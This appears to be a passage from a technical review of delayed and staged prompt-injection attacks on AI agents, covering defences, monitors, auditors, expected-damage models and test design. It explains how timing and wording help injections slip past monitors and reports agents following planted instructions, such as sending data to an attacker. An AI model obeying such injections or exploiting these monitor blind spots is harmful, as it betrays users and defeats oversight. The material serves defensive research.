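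| Defence | How it works | Original attacks that succeeded | Delayed attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSGuard | Judges each proposed tool call | 4 of 48 | 26 of 48 |
| PIGuard | Screens incoming text | 7 of 48 | 16 of 48 |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injections | 3 of 48 | 10 of 48 |

All three defences did much worse against the delayed versions. However, the rewriting also made the instructions less noticeable by presenting them as part of the user's work. The team didn't test a version with the new wording and no delay, which would have shown how much each change contributed.

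They also grouped 132 other attacks by *attack latency*, the number of steps between the injection and the agent's first departure from its task. PIGuard missed 26% of the attacks with the shortest latency and 42% of those with the longest. The groups again contained different attacks, found by a search that rewarded both success and delay, so their texts may differ in other ways.

The same search supplied training examples for the team's defence. On AgentDojo, the defence reduced the attack success rate against a small Qwen model from 36% to 4%. When the search did not reward delay, the rate fell to 7% instead. Most of the protection therefore came from other parts of the training, though searching for late-acting attacks seems to have helped a little.

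Spreading an injection over several places can also make it more successful. In *AgentLAB*, GPT-5.1 followed 2% of injections that made the whole demand at once and 22% of staged ones. For GPT-4o, the rate rose from 63% to 80%, while for Gemini 3 it barely changed. The comparison favours the staged attacks because software tailored them to each task and improved them using the agent's responses, while the all-at-once injections used a fixed template.

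Some delays come from the model rather than the attacker. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, counted the steps between a model reading an injection and making the harmful tool call. GPT-4o-mini usually acted at the next step and never took more than two. DeepSeek usually took two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and carried out the injected instruction last, up to 12 steps after reading it. A monitor that watches only the first few steps after a suspicious web page would miss those late calls.

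### When waiting pays

An attacker's best timing depends on what the defender checks. For example, suppose a check runs before every action and has a 10% chance of catching any injected text in its input. The agent reads an injection at step 2 and will follow it unless a check catches it. Following it would cause 1 unit of harm at step 3, when the agent has little access, and 10 units at step 18, when the agent is about to make a large payment.

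If the injection acts at step 3, it has to get past one check. If it waits until step 18, the result depends on whether later checks reread the history. With a catch rate of *c*, *k* independent checks that can see the text and damage *D*,

**Expected damage = *D* × (1 − *c*)ᵏ**

| When the attack acts | What each check reads | Checks that can see the text | Chance of getting through | Expected damage |
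|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 | Either | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Step 18 | The whole history | 16 | 18.5% | 1.85 |
| Step 18 | Only the newest observation | 1 | 90% | 9 |

Rereading the history reduces the expected damage of the delayed attack by almost four fifths. The delayed attack still has higher expected damage than the early one, with or without rereading, because the damage grows tenfold. With full rereading, the early attack would have the higher expected damage if the damage at step 18 were less than about 4.9 units, or if each check caught more than about 14% of the text it saw. If each check caught 20%, the expected damage would be 0.8 for the early attack and 0.28 for the delayed one.

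The calculation assumes that the agent is just as likely to follow the instruction after 16 steps as after one. Later text may weaken an old instruction, as it seems to have done when researchers moved injections further back in the context. If the checks reread everything, waiting would still help the attacker unless it cut the agent's chance of following the instruction by more than half. If the checks read only new observations, waiting would still help even if that chance fell by up to 90%.

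Waiting can also help an attacker. *AgentSys* (2026) points out that an injected instruction stays in the agent's working memory, so a longer task gives it more chances to succeed. An agent that ignores the instruction at step 3 may follow it at step 9, when it happens to fit what the agent is doing.

### Checks that share a blind spot

The figure of 1.85 also assumes that each check has an independent 10% chance of catching the attack. This is unlikely if one detector rereads the same text 16 times. If it misses the attack at step 3, it will probably miss the same wording at step 4.

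The table shows three detectors that each catch 10% of injections on the first reading. They differ only in how much a second reading helps.

| Detector | Chance of getting past 16 checks | Expected damage at step 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Has a fresh 10% chance at every check | 18.5% | 1.85 |
| Can't recognise half of injections, and has a 20% chance per check of catching the rest | 51% | 5.1 |
| Always catches one injection in ten and never catches the others | 90% | 9 |

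Rereading doesn't help the last detector, so the delayed attack does as much expected damage as it would if the detector read only new observations. An average catch rate on single texts doesn't distinguish between these detectors. To tell them apart, a tester would have to run the same attack past each one repeatedly as the task goes on.

Combining different defences doesn't help if they all miss the same attacks. Wang tried a keyword filter on memory, a second model that looked for suspicious tool queries, and markers that set tool results apart from instructions. In two kinds of attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, the injection succeeded in every run against each defence alone and against all three together, though there were only eight runs for each combination. Wang's explanation is that each defence watched the wrong channel. This fits the second model, which read outgoing queries while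 the injection arrived in incoming results, but it fits the markers less well, because they were placed around the tool results that carried the injection.

Later checks are more useful when they have new evidence. *AgentSentry* (2026) describes a defence that combines signs of an attack from several steps. In a test of 96 attacked workflows, with horizons of 3, 6, 12 or 24, the defence prevented the attacker's goal in 85. It also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless workflows. Protection weakened at longer horizons, where the evidence had to last longer.

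Half of the attacks made the agent quietly collect more data than the user had asked for. When the researchers turned off the part that combines evidence over time, the number of these attacks that succeeded rose from 7 to 43 out of 48. The other half changed the recipient of a message, and turning off the same part affected only one workflow. A wrong recipient is visible in a single action, but excessive collection may become clear only when several actions are viewed together.

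### Following an injection through its stages

Wang's main experiment measured where injections stop. Each injection contained a unique code, called a canary, and the software recorded whether the code appeared in something the agent read, something it wrote to memory, something a second agent read from that memory, and finally an outgoing tool call. Recording these stages gives more detail than a success rate about what happens between an injection reaching the agent and the harmful action.

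In one scenario, one agent read a hostile web page and wrote a summary, which a second agent used. The first agent read the code in every run.

| Model | Runs in which the code reached memory | Runs in which it reached an outgoing call |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
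| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Every injection that reached memory went on to cause the harmful call, so for these models the summary step determined whether the attack succeeded. An overall success rate would show that the Claude runs were safe, but not that the injected text had disappeared before the second agent could read it. Knowing where the text disappeared could help a defender decide where to put a check, such as on what the agent saves.

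The codes can't serve as a defence in normal use, because a real attacker won't include one. They may also miss some attacks, because a run would look clean at the summary stage if the summary kept the attacker's instruction but dropped the code. The Claude models may have recognised the instruction as hostile, or left it out because it wasn't relevant to the summary.

Wang also tested drift, a warning sign that needs no code and measures how far the wording of each action has moved from the user's task. In one attack on GPT-4o-mini, the agent read a poisoned record at step 1, sent the correct report at step 2, and emailed a second report to the attacker at step 3. Attacked and normal runs looked almost the same until the harmful email. A classifier trained on drift and other signals did no better than chance on kinds of attack it hadn't seen. Drift could help an investigator find the harmful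 step afterwards, but it appeared too late to prevent the harm.

Counting outgoing messages might work better in this case. Compromised GPT-4o-mini runs called the reporting tool 1.26 times on average, compared with 0.57 times in clean runs. A rule that allows one report per task would have blocked the second email no matter when the injection arrived. But it wouldn't have helped if the attacker had changed the recipient of the first email.

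### Auditing before consequential actions

Liu and colleagues use an auditor to check an agent's *boundary actions* just before they happen. These are messages or tool calls that would affect another system, make a lasting change or deliver a result. The auditor reads the original request, everything recorded so far and the exact action the agent proposes, then allows or blocks the action. It doesn't check ordinary reading and searching.

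This suits delayed attacks because the auditor can compare text from early in the task with the action it led to. A filter at the start checks the text before its purpose is clear, and a review at the end happens after the money is gone.

To test the idea, they built attacks on two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Each attack had to advance through at least two connected steps while the agent continued the user's task. They kept 479 successful attacks and paired each with a normal run of the same task. In 87% of the attacks, the injection advanced through three or more steps, and in 81% the agent still completed everything the user asked for. Because they kept only successful attacks, the sample can't be used to estimate how often such attacks work. The runs contained 3,112 boundary actions, of which 1,140 advanced an attack.

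The Path-Aligned Attribution auditor breaks each action into parts, such as the recipient and the amount. For each part, a language model identifies where the value came from and what led the agent to use it. The auditor blocks the action if two conditions are met. First, a source that an attacker could have written had an important effect that the user's request doesn't justify. Second, there is evidence that the source either steered the decision without authority or conflicted with something else in the record.

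In the refund case, the agent is allowed to copy an amount from the payment system's response, but not to treat a claim in that response as a reason to pay again. Blocking every action that depended on text an attacker could reach would have stopped 84% to 100% of legitimate boundary actions.

| Auditor, running on Claude Sonnet 5 | Agent audited | Harmful actions blocked | Other actions blocked |
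|---|---|---|---|
| Path-Aligned Attribution | Claude Code | 86% | 6% |
| Path-Aligned Attribution | Codex | 86% | 8% |
| ARGUS, an earlier auditor | Claude Code | 44% | 33% |
| ARGUS, an earlier auditor | Codex | 47% | 16% |

ARGUS scored lower partly because it doesn't judge final messages, which the test counted as letting them pass. On tool calls alone, it blocked 75% and 78% of harmful actions, but also 48% and 20% of other actions. The new auditor's performance depends on the model that runs it. With GPT-5.5, it blocked 68% of Codex's harmful actions and 14% of Codex's other actions.

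In the calculation above, one such audit before the payment at step 18 would reduce the delayed attack's expected damage from 9 units to about 1.3, if the auditor's mistakes were unrelated to those of the earlier check. A second identical audit would probably help much less. The attacked Codex runs contained about 2.4 harmful boundary actions on average, so the auditor often had more than one chance to stop the attack. It stopped 84% of the runs at the first harmful action and 89% at that action or a later one, a gain of only five percentage points. Some runs had no later chance, but the small gain is also consistent with an auditor that tends to miss the same attack twice.

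Blocking also disrupts honest users' work. With Claude Sonnet 5, the auditor interrupted 5% to 7% of the normal runs that included an outside action or a lasting change, and withheld the finished result in 8% to 14% of all normal runs. These results came from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether an agent could recover after a block or would find another way to do the same harm.

The auditor did worst on code review, where it caught between 33% and 78% of harmful actions depending on the agent and the model. It often failed to connect a final message to a report that the attack had corrupted earlier. It can also miss false information that looks like ordinary data if nothing else in the record contradicts it. Because the auditor reads the attacker's text, an attacker might write text to mislead it, which Liu and colleagues didn't test.

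### Why the number of steps can mislead

*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) tested whether a long gap between reading and acting means that the two have little to do with each other. It measured the distance between an injection and a sensitive action both by the number of recorded events between them and by the shortest path through the agent's records, which could include shortcuts. For example, if an agent saves a note at step 6 and reads it at step 24, the two steps are far apart in time but directly connected by the note.

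In 454 pairs of injections and sensitive actions from long tasks, the median distance was 23 events in order of time and 12 by the shortest path. A shorter path existed for 97% of the pairs. Half of the injections in this test told the agent to save something and retrieve it later, which made shortcuts more likely. In a set of shorter banking tasks without such notes, only 34% of the pairs had one. (The banking figure leaves out links between a tool call and its own result. Without those links, the figure for the long tasks was 91%.)

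A shortcut shows that the attacker's text could have influenced the action, but not that it did. After accounting for the number of steps, the type of attack and the model, Hossain and Haldar found no clear relationship between the size of the shortcut and the attack's success. They also tried blocking any sensitive action within two or three links of untrusted text. Measuring distance by the shortest path caught five harmful actions that counting steps missed, without blocking any additional harmless ones. That is too few to rule out chance (p = 0.0625), but following connections instead of counting steps is a reasonable idea.

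### Tracking where values come from

*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that does not use the number of steps. Before the task begins, a language model reads the user's request and trusted account information, then sets a rule for each sensitive detail of an action, such as the account that will receive a payment. The rule might allow only values from the request, or also values from a sender the user named or from the user's protected records. This model never reads the web pages and emails that could contain an injection.

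While the agent works, ordinary software labels each piece of content by its source. It bases each label on information from the platform, such as a verified email sender, and ignores any self-description in the text. Before a sensitive action, the software checks whether the proposed value appears in full in an acceptable source, and blocks the action if it doesn't.

In the invoice task, a suitable rule would accept a bank account only if it appeared in the request or the vendor database. It would reject the attacker's account number whether the agent read it in the email at step 1, on the website at step 6 or in the false correction at step 11. Waiting until step 12 or splitting the instruction across several pages wouldn't help the attacker, because the number would still come from text that an outsider can write.

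Ma and colleagues tested this with the staged injections from *AgentLAB*.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With DRIFT | With ROPE | User tasks completed under attack with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 25.4% | 0.0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 28.7% | not stated in the text | 0.0% | 45.7% |

DRIFT, an earlier defence, predicts the steps a task should need and uses a language model to judge departures from that plan. A staged attack can give the model a plausible reason for each departure, but such reasons don't affect a rule about sources. The test used AgentLAB's existing attacks, which were not designed to get around ROPE. In a separate test on another benchmark, an attacker that kept rewording its injections against ROPE also gained very little.

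### What origin tracking costs and misses

The strict rules also block legitimate work. With no attack present, GPT-4o-mini completed 47% of its tasks on AgentDyn, a harder benchmark, without a defence and 37% with ROPE. In one failed task, the user asked the agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. The payee's account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so ROPE blocked the payment. An invoice agent would have the same problem with a supplier that isn't in the database yet, and a person would have to confirm the account.

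How well the rules block attacks also depends on the model that writes them. When Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time on AgentDyn. The rate was 5.8% with Gemini 3 Flash, which often made the rules too loose. Preventing the model from loosening the default rules cut the rate to zero, but the agent then completed at most 18% of its tasks even when there was no attack.

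Across two benchmarks and all the models tested, 51 fixed attacks still succeeded. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, so there was no tool call to check. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to an acceptable recipient. For example, one user asked the agent to send a colleague an article summary, and the agent also sent the colleague a phishing link from the article. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive detail depend entirely on content that an attacker could write.

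Timing still has some effect because, although ROPE fixes its rules at the start, the list of acceptable values grows as the agent reads more trusted material. By step 11, an invoice agent might have seen the accounts of 50 genuine suppliers, and a late injection could persuade it to pay the wrong one. The attacker couldn't add a new account, so this would mainly be useful to a dishonest supplier already in the database. Acceptable values can also go out of date, because ROPE doesn't remove them when the record changes. The payment system would still need to recheck the record before paying.

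The protection depends on the accuracy of the platform's labels. If someone can forge a sender's identity or write to the vendor database, a false account number will look trustworthy at every step. Many platforms don't yet pass these labels to the agent. The operator also has to list every tool and detail that could cause harm, and anything missing from the list goes unchecked.

If a backdoored agent tried to pay an account whose number was stored in its weights, the payment would probably fail the same check, because the number wouldn't appear in any acceptable source. But origin tracking offers little protection against a harmful user. In the chain that destroyed a document, the user asked for every action and named the files to delete, so a rule that treats user requests as trusted would allow all three steps.

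## How to test an agent with attacks at different points

Only testing can show whether a defence holds at every step of a task. The most widely used tests are meant mainly for comparing models and defences, and they are useful for that. But they don't deliberately vary when an attack arrives, so they can't show whether an agent is safer early or late in a task.

### InjecAgent and the first tool result

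*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) pairs 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 test cases. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist, and a review contains an instruction to book an appointment. Each test begins after the agent has called the right tool and received the result containing the attack. An attack meant to cause immediate harm, such as unlocking a front door, succeeds only if the agent makes the harmful call as its next action. An attack meant to steal data succeeds only if the agent fetches the data and then sends it to the attacker.

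In this design the agent always sees the injection, so the success rate is the share of seen injections that it follows. For GPT-4 in a ReAct loop, that was 24%. We can't tell how often GPT-4 would have reached the injection on its own. We also can't compare this rate with one for later positions, because the injection is always in the first tool result.

The short scoring window also misses attacks that succeed after a delay. An agent that made another ordinary call before carrying out the injected instruction would count as having resisted it. In Wang's canary tests, DeepSeek sometimes carried out the instruction up to 12 steps later.

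The data-theft cases do follow the attack one step further. GPT-4 fetched the data in 33% of them, and once it had done so, it sent the data to the attacker 98% of the time.

### AgentDojo and fresh sessions

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent as it works through a whole task. It combines 97 user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases. The simulated emails, files and bank records contain marked places for injections. For each task, the designers wrote a sequence of tool calls that solves it, and used that sequence to put injections where the agent would look.

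The step at which the agent reads an injection therefore varies, but so do the source and the task, and any of the three could cause a difference in success rates. An attack also supplies text for every marked place, so an agent may read the same injection twice in one run.

The main attack in the original tests tells the agent to do the malicious task before the user's. The results therefore apply to injections that the agent is told to act on immediately, and may not hold for those that tell it to wait.

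Most of the tasks are also short. Some need up to 18 tool calls, but Mou and colleagues put the average at 4.19 steps, compared with 15.56 in their own benchmark. AgentHarm, which tests harmful requests from users, averages 3.47.

Tests of harmful requests usually make the request at the start of a new session (a cold start), when the open models in SODA were most likely to comply.

| Test | What stays fixed | What the results can't show |
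|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | The injection is in the first tool result, and scoring covers one or two actions | Exposure, the effect of later landing, delayed harm |
| AgentDojo | Places for injections, chosen in advance in mostly short tasks | Whether a difference between steps comes from timing, source or task |
| AgentHarm and similar tests | The harmful request opens the session | How the agent responds after routine work |

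Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 papers in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and found that existing benchmarks mostly use tasks that the user's request specifies in full. Real agents often have to take directions from something they read midway, such as a configuration file. A defence that discards every instruction in a tool result would score well on fully specified tasks but fail on tasks that depend on such directions. A timing test needs both kinds, or it will miss the legitimate tasks that fail when later steps are strictly filtered.

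### Clean runs before attacked runs

A sound test starts with runs that contain no attack. The tester logs what the agent reads at each step, and the log shows where and when an injection could reach the agent. Guo and colleagues ran each clean coding task three times and kept only the files that the agent opened every time. Mou and colleagues also checked which places an agent would reach, which left only 28 of 51 test environments with a usable place for an injection that the agent would read.

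Three runs are too few to show that an agent always opens a particular file. A file that the agent opens 80% of the time has a 51% chance of appearing in all three runs, but only an 11% chance of appearing in all of ten. It is better to record how often and at which step the agent reads each source. The tester can then compare these figures with those from the attacked runs to see whether the injection changed what the agent read and when.

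Clean runs also show how often the agent completes the task and how often the scoring rule falsely detects an attack. Other runs should replace the injection with harmless text of the same length, because extra text could distract the agent regardless of its content.

### Changing only the reading order

The next step is to keep the same text in the same source and change when the agent reads it. In the invoice task, the false bank details would stay on the supplier's website. The user would ask the agent to open the website first in one version of the request, after the second invoice in another, and after adding up the total in a third. Guo and colleagues used this method in their shuffled workflow task.

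If a task has a fixed length, moving the injection later puts more steps before it and fewer after it. An injection at step 3 of 12 has nine steps after it, while one at step 11 has only one. If the late attack fails, the agent may have become harder to mislead, or there may have been too few steps left for the attack to succeed. Testers can separate these explanations by using tasks of different lengths. For example, a tester could put either two or ten harmless steps before the injection and either two or ten after it, making four versions. The extra steps should be ordinary work, such as processing more invoices.

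Testers can build long tasks by joining existing ones, as Guo and colleagues did when they combined six to eight AgentDojo tasks into a single request. A list of unrelated errands may not commit an agent to its work as much as one long job does, so the test should include both kinds. A late position is worth testing only if the agent reaches it in nearly all the clean runs.

The attack also has to succeed in some runs and fail in others, or changing its timing can have little effect on the success rate. The tester can adjust the attack's strength on separate tasks, then keep the wording fixed during the test. It also helps to test the different positions in random order over the same days, since a provider might update a hosted model partway through.

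### Confirming that the agent read the injection

The logs should contain everything the tools returned, so that the tester can search for the exact text of the injection, as Guo and colleagues did. Counting tool calls, as Rashidi did, isn't reliable enough. If a tool shortens or summarises its results, an exact search can miss an injection whose meaning got through, so someone has to check those runs by hand. If the attack is a change made between a check and an action, there may be no text to find, so the logs should also record when each of the three happened.

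Suppose the website comes last in 100 runs of the invoice task. The agent pays without opening it in 50 runs, reads the false details but ignores them in 40, and follows them in 10. The agent therefore resisted 40 of the 50 attacks it read, or 80%. Counting the runs in which it never opened the website as resistance would wrongly raise that figure to 90%. If the next version always opened the website and was equally cautious, the attack's overall success rate would double from 10% to 20%.

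### Runs that stop early

Some runs stop after the agent has read the injection but before anyone can see how it would have responded. A server may crash, or the run may reach its turn limit. Medical researchers use *survival analysis* to handle the same problem when patients leave a trial early. They include each patient's data for as long as they can observe that patient, and testers can treat runs the same way.

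For each step *k* after the agent reads the injection, the tester calculates

*h*ₖ = *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ

where *n*ₖ is the number of runs still going without harm at the start of that step, and *d*ₖ is the number in which the harmful action happens during it. Here is an invented example with 100 exposed runs, 25 of which stopped because of a server failure.

| Steps after reading | Runs still going | Harmful action | Task finished safely | Stopped by the failure |
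|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 70 | 7 | 13 | 25 |
| 3 | 25 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The harmful action happened in 24 runs, but reporting a 24% success rate would count all 25 interrupted runs as safe. Without the failure, 50 runs would have started step 3. A fifth of the runs observed at that step ended in harm, so step 3 adds an estimated 10% of the original runs. By the same reasoning, 20 runs would have started step 4, which adds 4%. The estimated success rate is therefore 10% + 7% + 10% + 4% = 31%.

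Runs that finish the task need different treatment from interrupted runs, because the attack can't succeed in an episode after the agent has finished. Finishing is therefore a *competing event*. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a common method, would give 48% here if the tester entered finished runs as interrupted, but that is an estimate of what would happen if tasks never ended.

Similarly, a run that finishes before the agent reads the injection counts as unexposed, but one that crashes before then has an unknown outcome.

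The calculation assumes that the interrupted runs would have continued like the others. That is reasonable for a server failure but less so for a turn limit, because turn limits mostly stop runs in which the agent is slow or confused. They also leave fewer steps after a late injection. A tester should report how many runs stopped early and why. Zhan and colleagues did something similar for outputs they couldn't score, by publishing one success rate for valid outputs and another for all outputs.

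### Six results to report

Exposure, conditional success and overall success should appear separately for every position, and so should three further results.

| Result | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Damage | Average loss per attacked run, and the largest loss |
| Task completion | Share of user tasks completed, with and without an attack |
| Time to detection | Steps and clock time from landing to the first alert, and the share of attacks never detected |

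An attack that succeeds more often can lower task completion less. In tests by Mou and colleagues, GPT-4.1's completion score was 79% without an attack. One style of injection succeeded 58% of the time and lowered that score to 41%. Another succeeded 76% of the time but lowered the score only to 74%, so users would have had less reason to suspect it.

Debenedetti and colleagues report the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task with no harmful side effects. This measure is sensible, but it groups runs in which both the user and the attacker got what they wanted with runs in which the agent simply failed. The first kind is harder to notice and should be counted separately.

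Average detection times can mislead if they leave out undetected attacks. A monitor that immediately catches the one obvious attack in ten and misses the rest would look faster than one that catches nine in ten after a few steps. The analysis should include undetected attacks and record their detection times as longer than the observation period.

### Following the run into later sessions

To test the effect of a planted note, the tester should keep the agent's memory and skills after the episode, open a new session and send more requests. Some requests should relate to the planted content, since a false memory about payments may do nothing until the user asks for a payment. Others should be unrelated. The tester should also send the same requests to a copy of the agent whose earlier episode contained no attack. The difference in behavior between the two copies is the effect of the planted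 content.

Every run needs to start from a fresh copy of the saved state. Otherwise, a note planted in one run could cause harm in the next, and the tester would attribute that harm to the wrong position. The number of later sessions should also be the same for every position, because each session gives the attack another chance to succeed.

### How many runs each position needs

To tell two success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, the approximate number of runs needed at each position is

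*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, which is the chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For success rates of 20% and 30%, this gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

| Success rates to tell apart | Runs per position |
|---|---|
| 20% and 60% | 20 |
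| 20% and 40% | 79 |
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,090 |
| 2% and 4% | About 1,140 |

Rashidi used 20 runs per position, which was just enough to detect the gap between 60% at depth 1 and 20% at depth 2. With 20 runs, the chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% is only about 11%, so finding no significant difference between later depths is very weak evidence that they are the same.

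Only runs in which the agent reads the injection count toward a conditional success rate. If the agent reads it in 35% of runs, as it did at Rashidi's depths 2 and 3, the tester needs about 830 runs to get 290 that count. At depth 5, where the agent read it in only 5% of runs, the tester would need 5,800. Writing tasks that reach the late positions makes more sense than running that many.

Guo and colleagues made 360 runs for each position in the reading order, and their confidence intervals imply that the agent read the injection in roughly 280 of them. That is nearly enough to tell a 20% rate from a 30% rate. But the rates they found were much lower, and confirming a difference like the one between 6.8% and 3.5% would take about 700 exposed runs per position.

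With small models, writing enough different tasks is harder than paying for the runs. Rashidi's 460 runs cost less than $0.36 in total, so 290 runs at each of five positions would cost little more than a dollar at the same rate. Long tasks on the strongest models would cost far more.

### Repeated runs and many positions

Running 20 tasks 15 times each gives 300 runs, but not 300 independent pieces of evidence. If an attack works on a task once, it will probably work on the same task again. With *m* runs per task and a correlation of ρ between them, the effective number of runs is

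*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

If ρ is 0.3, the 300 runs estimate the attack's success rate on new tasks about as precisely as 58 independent runs would. Rashidi set the temperature to zero, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so repeating those tasks would have added even less information.

Repeating runs is still useful because, even at zero temperature, one of Rashidi's tasks ended without a tool call in one run and after three calls in another. Testing every task with the attack at every position also helps, because comparing positions within a task largely cancels out differences in difficulty between tasks. The analysis should treat the task, not the run, as the independent unit.

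Comparing many positions raises the chance of a false positive. Five positions make ten pairs, and if timing had no effect and the ten comparisons were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one appeared significant at the usual 5% level. The comparisons overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The simplest correction is to require a significance level of 0.5% for each pair. Detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 30% then takes about 490 runs per position, up from 290. A tester who mainly wants to know whether attacks succeed less often later in the task could plan one test for a trend instead.

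A result from attacks at one position also may not hold at another, and even the ranking of models may change. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) describes a suitable way to check this by running 13 models through the same four AgentDojo environments under two kinds of attack.

### Attackers who choose the timing

Suppose a defence lowers an attack's success rate from 40% to 5% at step 1 but leaves it at 30% at step 6. An attacker who knows this will choose step 6, so the attacker's highest success rate falls only from 40% to 30%. A test at step 1 alone would greatly exaggerate the benefit, so the tester has to search for the attacker's best step again after adding each defence.

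The results also depend on how much the attacker knows. Averaged over all five depths, Rashidi's attacks succeeded 18% of the time. An attacker who always chose depth 1 would have succeeded in 60% of tasks, and one who knew the best depth for each task would have succeeded in 75%. The 75% figure is generous to the attacker because it counts the best of five attempts at each task.

Choosing the best position from noisy results exaggerates its success rate. If the true rate were 20% at all five positions and each had 20 runs, the highest measured rate would average about 31%. The tester should therefore choose the position on one set of tasks and measure its success on another.

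The attacker should be able to improve an attack's text as well as its timing. Wang and colleagues found that 14 of 37 papers on attacks used automated methods to optimise the text, while tests of defences still relied mainly on fixed templates. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) adapted two such methods to AgentDojo. The more successful one uses a language model to propose an injection, check how the target responds and try again. It succeeded in 45% of attempts against the small open model Qwen3-4B.

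Against GPT-5, the attack succeeded in about 5% of single attempts, and at least once in four attempts in 30% of cases. Four attempts that each succeed 5% of the time can't produce more than 20%, so the two figures probably don't cover the same set of attempts. Injections developed on the smaller models didn't transfer to GPT-5, so a tester has to develop the attack against the agent under test.

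This kind of search can itself be biased about timing. Hofer and colleagues scored each injection on the agent's first response, which favours attacks that act immediately. To find delayed attacks, the search would have to score the whole run. Each position should also get the same number of attempts at improving the injected text, or the position with the most attempts will look the most dangerous.

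### What developers report

AI companies publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports results by surface (the kind of software the agent is using), number of attempts and whether safeguards were on. According to VentureBeat, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the agent operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

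If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 86% after ten attempts. The rate was lower than that even after 200, so almost every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while in others an early attempt succeeded. Attempts at the same scenario are therefore correlated, which is also why repeated runs of one task are less informative than they seem.

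Later results are generally lower.

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, one attempt | 7.03%, or 2.09% with safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general test, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, average | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

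The coding figures come from VentureBeat, and the browser and Gray Swan figures come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. No attack succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios, which is impressive but still consistent with a true success rate of about 2% in similar scenarios.

The GPT-5.6 figure comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which notes that it is an average over OpenAI's test environments, not the chance of a breach in real use. The 2.87% in the last row is 100% minus the 97.13% robustness score that Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*. The two OpenAI tests may differ, so the drop from 3.77% to 2.87% isn't necessarily an improvement.

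None of these figures is broken down by the step at which the injection reached the agent. The number of attempts doesn't show this either, because the 200th attempt is another try at the attack, not the 200th step of a task. The figures also don't cover Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, whose system cards may break down their results differently.

Developers could add some of this information without running new tests by logging the step at which each injection first enters the agent's context. For each step, they could then report how often injections reached the agent and how often those injections succeeded. These figures would still mix the effects of timing and source, so isolating the effect of timing would take a separate experiment that changes only the order in which the agent reads the material.
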